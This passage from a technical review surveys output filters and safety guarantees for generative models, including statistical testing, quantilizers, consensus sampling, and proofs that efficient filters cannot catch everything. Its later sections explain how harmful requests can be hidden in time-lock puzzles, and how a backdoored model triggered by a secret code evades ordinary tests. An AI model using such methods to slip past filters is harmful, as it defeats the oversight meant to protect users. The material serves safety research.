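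Keeping the total below 1% by tightening each filter's limit would be impractical. Each of the 132 filters would need a limit of about 0.0076%, and checking just one would take roughly 40,000 valid outputs without a false trigger. Testing the whole set as a single filter is much easier. If all 132 filters together reject none of 300 fresh valid outputs, we can conclude with the same 95% confidence that the set rejects fewer than 1% of valid outputs. Kim and colleagues do not report such a test.

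Testing the whole set also avoids guessing how its parts combine. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards separately and estimated that together they would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%.

### Filters rewritten to pass

The limits in the table apply to a filter that someone wrote before seeing the test outputs. PALLA instead tests each filter on the same valid outputs that GPT-5.4-mini was given when writing it, and reuses them each time GPT-5.4-mini revises a failed filter.

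Even without feedback, repeated attempts make the test easier to pass. A filter that rejects 10% of valid outputs has a 23% chance of rejecting none of 14. If GPT-5.4-mini writes five such filters and their rejections are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. With feedback, the model can add an exception for the output that caused the failure.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, show how much it can matter to choose a filter's cutoff on separate data. In one of their methods, a language model votes 16 times on a mathematical proof, and the filter rejects the proof if enough votes are against it. When they chose the cutoff on the test proofs, the filter caught 38.4% of invalid proofs while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

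They then chose the cutoff on 100 other valid proofs. For 90% confidence that it met the 5% limit, a filter could reject at most one of the 100. But at least two had received all 16 votes against them, so no usable cutoff met the limit, and the filter caught no invalid proofs. A second method, which checks specific proposed errors, still worked with the separate data. It caught 77.6% of invalid proofs, compared with 70.4% with the reused data.

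Reusing data therefore doesn't always make a filter look better than it is. But Nie and colleagues adjusted only one number, while GPT-5.4-mini can rewrite an entire function, so it has far more ways to fit the test.

Correcting for the number of candidates does not fully solve the problem either. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) simulates choosing the best of several candidates and then estimating its true value from the same data. Error margins widened to allow for the number of candidates were reliable on average, but they were wrong too often when the best-looking candidate was not the best.

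### Evidence that the filters did little harm

The outside collections that Kim and colleagues added to the test give some protection against the shift. They included the 390 TypeScript solutions, 400 SQL queries, 1,000 molecules and 388 safe summaries written by GPT-5.5. A filter that rejects none of 390 independent solutions probably rejects fewer than 0.8% of solutions like them.

But this is little evidence about valid programs in a style the collection lacks. PALLA accepted the filter against blank space, so at most about three of the 390 solutions can have begun with blank space, and the collection would not have protected Gemma.

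The number of solved TypeScript problems, which rose or held steady, also suggests that the filters were not rejecting most correct programs.

Counting solved problems is a weak test for smaller losses, however, because the system replaces each rejected program with a new one. Suppose half of a model's programs for a problem are correct, and the filters wrongly reject a fifth of the correct programs and none of the others. The share of released programs that are correct falls from 50% to 44%, but the chance of solving the problem within ten tries falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%.

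The MLIR results allow a more direct estimate of how often the filters reject valid programs. Of Qwen-14B's 200 unfiltered programs, 55 were valid, and 22 were invalid programs that the filters missed. In the filtered system, 142 programs were valid and 58 were invalid, a ratio of about 2.45 to 1. To produce that ratio while passing 22 invalid programs, the filters must have accepted about 54 of the 55 valid ones. This suggests that they falsely trigger on about 2% of valid programs, although the true rate could be as high as about 25% given chance variation in the 200 filtered programs alone.

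### Why a catch rate is not an error rate

A filter with a very high catch rate can still leave a high error rate if the model rarely produces good outputs. If a filter catches 99.3% of bad outputs, the figure for Qwen-1.5B on TypeScript, and never rejects good ones, the system releases about four bad outputs for every 100 good ones on a prompt where 16% of the model's outputs are good. On a prompt where only 0.5% are good, it releases about 139. The catch rate may also vary between prompts. The 99.3% figure is an average over 50 problems and depends on only three missed programs, so we can't tell from it where the misses are concentrated.

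### Reusing old labels

An operator can often estimate the residual error rate from outputs that people or a compiler labelled before filtering. For a fixed prompt, the operator can run the filters on these outputs and discard any the filters reject, just as the filtered system would. The remaining outputs are a fair sample of what the filtered system will release, and their labels are still correct.

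Jin and Ren use the same idea to correct conformal prediction. They recalibrate the prediction sets using only the old labelled cases that the selection rule would also have chosen. In their experiments, the ordinary sets were wrong too often or too rarely for the selected cases, while the recalibrated sets met the target accuracy. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction.

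In best-of-N, whether an output is selected depends on the others in its batch, so checking each old output separately isn't enough. Jin and Ren handle such cases by putting each old case in the place of the new one and checking whether the rule would have selected it.

The method has several limits:

- **Few survivors.** Showing that the residual error rate is below 1% takes about 300 survivors with no errors among them. At an acceptance rate of 10%, that means labelling about 3,000 outputs, and at 1%, about 30,000.
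- **Many prompts.** The operator has to estimate the error rate for each prompt and then average the results. Of Qwen-1.5B's 500 unfiltered test programs, about 83 would survive its filters, fewer than two per problem. A problem with a 2% acceptance rate would have only an 18% chance of any survivor among ten programs. Leaving out problems without survivors would remove the very ones where errors are likely to be most common.
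- **Reused outputs.** If GPT-5.4-mini wrote the filters to catch errors in this same batch, too few of its errors will survive.
- **Token masking.** A mask replaces endings instead of discarding outputs, so the survivors have the wrong proportions. The operator could reweight them using the probabilities of the allowed tokens, but a few outputs may then dominate the estimate.
- **Retraining.** A retrained model has a new base distribution, and may often make errors that never appeared in the old sample.

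### Outputs that nobody finishes

When a filter stops a draft early, nobody finds out whether the finished draft would have been good. Statisticians call this kind of missing information *censoring*.

Censoring can make a mistaken filter permanent. Once the system rejects outputs that begin with blank space, later batches contain no valid programs that begin that way, so the operator can't use those batches to discover the mistake. If the operator switched to a model like Gemma, the system would continually discard good programs. The only visible signs would be more draws per output and more prompts without an answer.

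Learning from accepted outputs alone can make a filter worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study lenders and other decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept. In an example from their proof, every case is good, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The model has one adjustable number, and any change that raises its rating of the rare type lowers its rating of the common type. With all the labels, the best setting is zero, which accepts everyone.

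If the number starts even slightly above zero, the model accepts only the rare type. The retraining data then contains only good cases of that type, which pushes the number as high as it can go. Even though the population never changes, the model ends up as far as possible from the best setting, rejects 90% of good cases, and never receives a label that shows the error.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about unlabelled cases, within known limits on how likely they are to be good. This bounds how far the model can be from the right answer, but the bound is loose when many cases are unlabelled and little is known about them. If nobody has completed any of a filter's rejected drafts, anywhere from none to all of them could have turned out good.

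Letting a small random sample of the drafts finish provides the missing evidence. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-review system at Pinterest with the opposite gap in its evidence. Reviewers normally label every item the model sends them, but they see only a sample of the items it passes automatically. The system records each item's probability q of being audited and counts each audited item as 1/q items in the estimate, so an audited item that had a one-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50.

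A filtered system could estimate its false triggers by occasionally letting the model finish a draft that triggered the filter and sending the result to the oracle instead of the user. Suppose the filter triggers 10,000 times, the system completes a random 2% of those drafts, and 6 of the 200 turn out to be good. The estimate is 300 false triggers, or 3% of rejections, with a 95% interval from about 110 to 650.

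With CARS, the audit should use only the first draw for each prompt. CARS removes each rejected beginning from later draws, so a beginning that the model would have written hundreds of times may appear in the records only once.

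## Which guarantees hold after the shift?

Some guarantees still hold after the filter changes because they don't involve probabilities, as when a compiler checks every program. Others hold because they include a limit on how much the probabilities can change. The rest rely on measurements, which an operator has to repeat after each change.

| What the operator can promise | What the promise depends on | Where it stops |
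|---|---|---|
| Every released output meets a specification | A correct checker | Errors the specification leaves out |
| No error becomes more than a set number of times as common | A base distribution, or several models, with few such errors | Errors that were already common |
| The finished system's error rate is below a limit | Fresh labelled outputs from that exact system | Later changes to the system or its users |
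| The long-run rate of mistaken estimates stays below a limit | Feedback during use | Any single decision |

### Checking every output

If a system releases a program only after a compiler has accepted it, every released program compiles. This holds for any model, prompt or set of earlier filters, even if someone has trained the model against the compiler. Of Qwen-1.5B's filtered programs, 30% did not compile. Running the compiler last would have removed them, though it might have left some problems without a program.

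*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* checks types while the model generates code. Suppose a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. A mask based only on TypeScript's grammar would let the model move on to the next argument. The type-based mask searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and allows only continuations that can lead to a valid type.

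In 636 attempts at HumanEval problems, the mask reduced Gemma 2 27B's compilation failures from 15 to 2. But only 71.2% of the programs passed their tests, up from 69.5%, so more than a quarter compiled but were wrong. Across HumanEval and a second problem set, the mask made 26 more of the model's programs compile, of which 17 were correct and nine were wrong.

Two failures remained because the guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes. A model can fail to finish when the mask blocks its preferred continuation. When the mask stopped CodeLlama 34B from using `.sort` on a number, the model used `.toString` instead and kept adding operations without finishing. A deployed system could withhold unfinished programs, so the guarantee would hold but some requests would get no answer.

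The method also increased the median time per program by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on the second set. It supports only part of TypeScript, and its proof covers the mathematical design rather than the 11,249 lines of Python that implement it. Running the official compiler on the finished program would catch compile errors that bugs in the Python let through.

Unlike language models, image generators and robot planners often start with random noise and turn it into a finished sample over many small steps. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) proves that such a model can be made to end every run inside a chosen safe set, without retraining.

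The method needs a *barrier function* h(x), which is zero or more for safe samples and negative for unsafe ones. Sampling starts from random noise, which is almost always outside the safe set, so the method adds slack to h(x), enough at first to include the noise, and shrinks it to zero by the last step. At each step, it draws the random part of the movement and then adds the smallest correction that keeps h(x) plus the slack at zero or above. Because no slack remains after the last step, the final sample must be safe.

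For example, suppose a sample is a single number that has to end at 2 or more. It starts at −6, and the slack shrinks so that the lowest allowed values after the next four steps are −4, −2, 0 and 2. The model's first step leads to −5, so the method pushes the number up to −4. The next two steps lead to −1 and 1, which need no push. The last step leads to 1.5, so the method pushes the number up to 2.

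Every sample met its constraint in all of the experiments. However, the method has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step, and it changes the distribution. Unlike a token mask, it can alter an output that would have been valid anyway. In the example, the number might have reached 2 without the first push. Most of the pushes come early, when the sample has little detail to disturb.

The method also needs a formula for safety. For a robot, this can be its distance from an obstacle, but nobody has an exact formula for whether an image is harmful. The method could use a classifier's score instead, but the guarantee would then cover only the score, and the pushes could lead to images that the classifier misjudges.

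### Fixing the acceptance rate in advance

Resampling makes an output at most 1/α times as common, which is little comfort on a prompt where α is tiny. A *quantilizer* fixes the rate in advance. It ranks possible actions by a score and picks at random from the top share q of the base distribution, keeping their relative odds. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal of the idea. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the limit for any action a as

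Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

If the base distribution produces a disastrous action once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% chooses it at most once in 1,000. One that uses the top 1% chooses it at most once in 100. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action would take the disastrous one every time if it scored highest.

Best-of-10 has the same cap of ten, but the quantilizer's outputs score higher. On average, they rank above 95% of the base distribution, compared with 91% for best-of-10. Resampling until an output lands in the top 10% takes ten draws on average, the same number best-of-10 uses. MIRI notes that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way. It is difficult to apply in practice because the operator has to know which score marks the top 10% for each prompt.

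The limit on loss also requires that any effect the score leaves out can only do harm, or at least that its benefits have a known limit. Suppose the score ignores an effect worth −9,000 points for the top-scoring tenth of actions and +1,000 for the rest. The effect averages zero over the base distribution, but a quantilizer that samples only from the top tenth loses 9,000 points every time. Carey proves that if the hidden benefits have no limit, the possible loss has no limit either.

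He also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In a pinball game, for instance, a player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the flawed scores in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human games, so they only approximated a true quantilizer.

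The cap also multiplies over repeated choices. If each choice can become ten times as likely, a particular series of three can become 1,000 times as likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers will reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because they restrict every decision rather than only the dangerous ones.

### Requiring several models to agree

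A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, relax this requirement by using k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
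3. Release the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is not released, try again, up to R rounds in total, and then refuse.

With three models, of which two are safe, the third step gives results like these:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 64% |
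| 3% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

An output that only one model is likely to write almost never gets through. In any one round, the chance of drawing and releasing a given output is exactly the average of its s lowest probabilities, which is at most its average probability under the safe models. Adding this up over all bad outputs and R rounds limits the chance of releasing a bad output to R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, suppose two of three models each produce a bad output once in 10,000 requests and the third always does. With s = 2 and ten rounds, the filter releases a bad output at most once in 1,000 requests.

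This limits harm per request, which can be much lower than harm per answer. If Z is the chance that one round releases an answer, the share of released answers that are bad is at most the safe models' average risk divided by Z. In the example, that limit is 0.1% if Z is 10%. But if Z is 0.1%, ten rounds produce an answer for only about 1% of requests, and up to 10% of those answers could be bad.

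Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 20%, Z is at least 10%, so the system refuses at most 0.9ᴿ of requests after R rounds. This bound is 35% after ten rounds and 1% after 44.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on overlap between good models. These models can word the same answer in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. The method is therefore better suited to yes-or-no decisions and other short, tightly specified answers. It also fails if the models share a blind spot, because then too few of them are safe.

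One test of the method used images that secretly encoded a made-up credit card number. Inspecting the image alone would not reveal the number, but the model that hid it gave the image a far higher probability than the other models did. In 30 trials with three sources, one of them unsafe, the method never released such an image. It refused 37% of requests with one round and none with four. This was an easy case because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

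### Testing the finished system

Thirty trials without a failure are also weak evidence. Kalai and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe images runs up to 12%. The earlier figure of about 300 clean outputs for a 1% limit comes from a general rule. If the residual error rate is ε, the chance of no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε. An operator who finds no errors in 3,000 outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Reaching the same conclusion takes about 4,700 outputs if the test finds one error and about 6,300 if it finds two.

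The filters have to stay unchanged after the test. The test needs outputs that nobody has used to write or tune a filter, and they should come from independent prompts like those in real use.

As with PALLA's rewritten filters, repeated attempts raise the chance of passing the test at least once, even if each attempt uses new outputs. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 50% chance of passing a 300-output test at least once in 14 attempts.

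Mistakes by the oracle also weaken the result. If the oracle catches only 49% of bad outputs, as the average judge did in Iyengar's study, finding no errors in 300 outputs supports an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate instead of 1%.

The limit is also an average over prompts. Suppose all of a system's errors come from one kind of request, which makes up 1% of traffic and gets a bad answer half the time. The overall error rate is 0.5%. If that kind of request grows to 10% of traffic, the rate rises to 5% without any change to the system.

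Almost any later change to the system invalidates the test, including raising the maximum number of draws. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard prompt, going from one draw to ten nearly tripled the share of bad outputs. An exception is adding a new filter that provably rejects only bad outputs. On every prompt, the system then releases no more bad outputs and no fewer good ones than before, so the old limit on bad outputs still holds.

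### Adjusting the filter during use

A system that receives feedback can keep correcting itself instead of relying on one test. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this idea to robots. A learned model estimates how safe the controller's next action is, and the method puts a range around the estimate. If the range suggests that the action might be unsafe, the filter switches to a safer controller. The method adjusts its switching threshold based on the errors it has observed.

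Such adjustments can control a long-run average. Suppose the range widens by 0.95 units whenever it is wrong and narrows by 0.05 units whenever it is right. If its width stays within fixed limits, the widening and narrowing must balance over time, so in the long run one range in 20 is wrong, even if conditions keep changing.

Huriot and colleagues prove that the long-run rate of wrong ranges is no higher than a level the operator sets. They call this a soft safety guarantee, because it doesn't protect any single decision. At a 5% level, a robot could meet the guarantee with 950 correct ranges on an open road and 50 wrong ones at a busy junction. In simulations, the method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold did, especially in unfamiliar situations.

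Learned filters are known to be less reliable in unfamiliar situations. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, point out that such filters can confidently classify a new hazard as safe. Their method sets a threshold for the model's uncertainty and steers the robot away from situations where the uncertainty exceeds it.

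Language-model filters rarely get the feedback that this kind of adjustment needs. A robot can compare its estimate with what happens next, but a chatbot's operator usually doesn't find out whether an accepted answer was right unless someone labels it.

The vehicle filter from the first section, which overrides the controller if none of N sampled action sequences is safe, has a probabilistic guarantee too, but it concerns unnecessary braking. Park and colleagues want to avoid overriding when more than a share ε of the sampling distribution is safe, and they keep the chance of that mistake below β by choosing

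N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1).

With ε at 10% and β at 10⁻¹⁶, N is 757. The reasoning is similar to that for testing a finished system, except that the conclusion here rests on finding no *safe* samples instead of no unsafe ones. For this yes-or-no question, the simpler formula (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β would require only 350 samples.

The limit depends on where the samples come from. Park and colleagues compared a sampler that explores several routes with one that concentrates on a single route. Both met the 10% limit, but the single-route sampler overrode the controller at 5,730 positions, compared with 4,672 on the same grid for the other sampler. A poor sampler can satisfy the guarantee but brake more often because it rarely finds the available safe routes.

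A separate proof guarantees that the filter prevents collisions, assuming that it can predict the vehicles' movements exactly and does not have to intervene at the first step. The filter always keeps a stored sequence of actions that brings the vehicle safely to a stop. In tests with five vehicles, the filter reduced collisions from 15 in 100 cases to none, and it intervened in 38 cases. Without the proof, no collisions in 100 cases would support only an upper limit of about 3% on the collision rate.

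### When no efficient filter can work

None of these methods protects against every possible model and every kind of harm. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that no efficient filter can do so if certain kinds of cryptography are secure.

The main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A small example is to square the number 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024, and this exponent can be replaced by 4, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. If a large enough number is used instead of 77, finding its factors is thought to be infeasible, so anyone who doesn't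 already know them has to do all the squaring.

Such a puzzle can conceal a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and follows the request, while a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The other results use different assumptions:

| What the filter checks | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
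| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts, when the user and model share a secret key | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts, when the model has a public key | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | All efficient filters, even those slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

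Nobody has proved these assumptions, so a new algorithm could disprove one of them. Fast factoring would break the squaring puzzle, and a powerful enough quantum computer could factor quickly. Newer puzzles rely on a version of *learning with errors*, the problem of solving equations that contain small random mistakes. That version may resist quantum computers, but an attack on it could undermine those puzzles.

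The proofs that polynomial-time filters fail don't require code-breaking to take exponential time. A faster algorithm for a general problem such as 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, would therefore not be enough to undermine those proofs if it still took longer than polynomial time. Breaking an assumption would only remove a proof that filters fail, without showing that they work.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their result for output filters applies only when neither the model nor the filter can consult the test that decides what is harmful. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using a compiler to block programs that don't compile.

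### Is there a floor on harmful outputs?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue more broadly that if training makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible, and the filter can query the model only a limited number of times, some harmful outputs must get through.

This is true of a system that always has to release one of its draws. If a share b of the outputs for a prompt is harmful, all N draws are harmful with probability bᴺ, and then even a perfect checker has to release a harmful one. With b at 10% and four draws, that happens once in 10,000 requests. A system that can refuse doesn't have this problem, and one that refuses everything releases no harmful output. The supporting theorems, for which the paper gives only proof sketches, show that hard cases exist, but not that every combination of model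 and filter has a minimum rate of harmful output above zero.

The experiments used prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The table shows the share of released answers that were harmful when a filter chose the least risky of its draws:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

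The rate was still falling by two or three percentage points between 16 and 64 queries, both here and with two other kinds of filter. The data are consistent with either a continued slow decline or a plateau above zero, which is how Dutt and colleagues interpret them. The decline would also slow if nearly every draw were harmful on a few prompts, or if the filter ranked harmful answers as safe. Both the filter and the harm labels relied largely on keywords, so some of the labels may be wrong too.

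### Worst cases and ordinary errors

Worst-case theorems show that no filter of a certain kind works for every model, but they don't predict how often a particular filter will fail. Most of the errors Kim and colleagues studied were easy to recognise, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

The theorems matter more when someone wants a filter to fail. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular 40-bit code. A random 40-bit string matches the code about once in a trillion tries, so a test with 3,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly miss it. The test result would still be correct for ordinary users, but it would offer no protection against a user who knows the code and can trigger the behaviour every time.

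Consensus sampling could still help, because its limit applies to each prompt separately. If two of three models answer the coded prompt safely, the third has little influence on what the system releases. This is consistent with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety, because Kalai and colleagues compare the models' probabilities instead of inspecting the output, and they assume that enough of the other models are safe.
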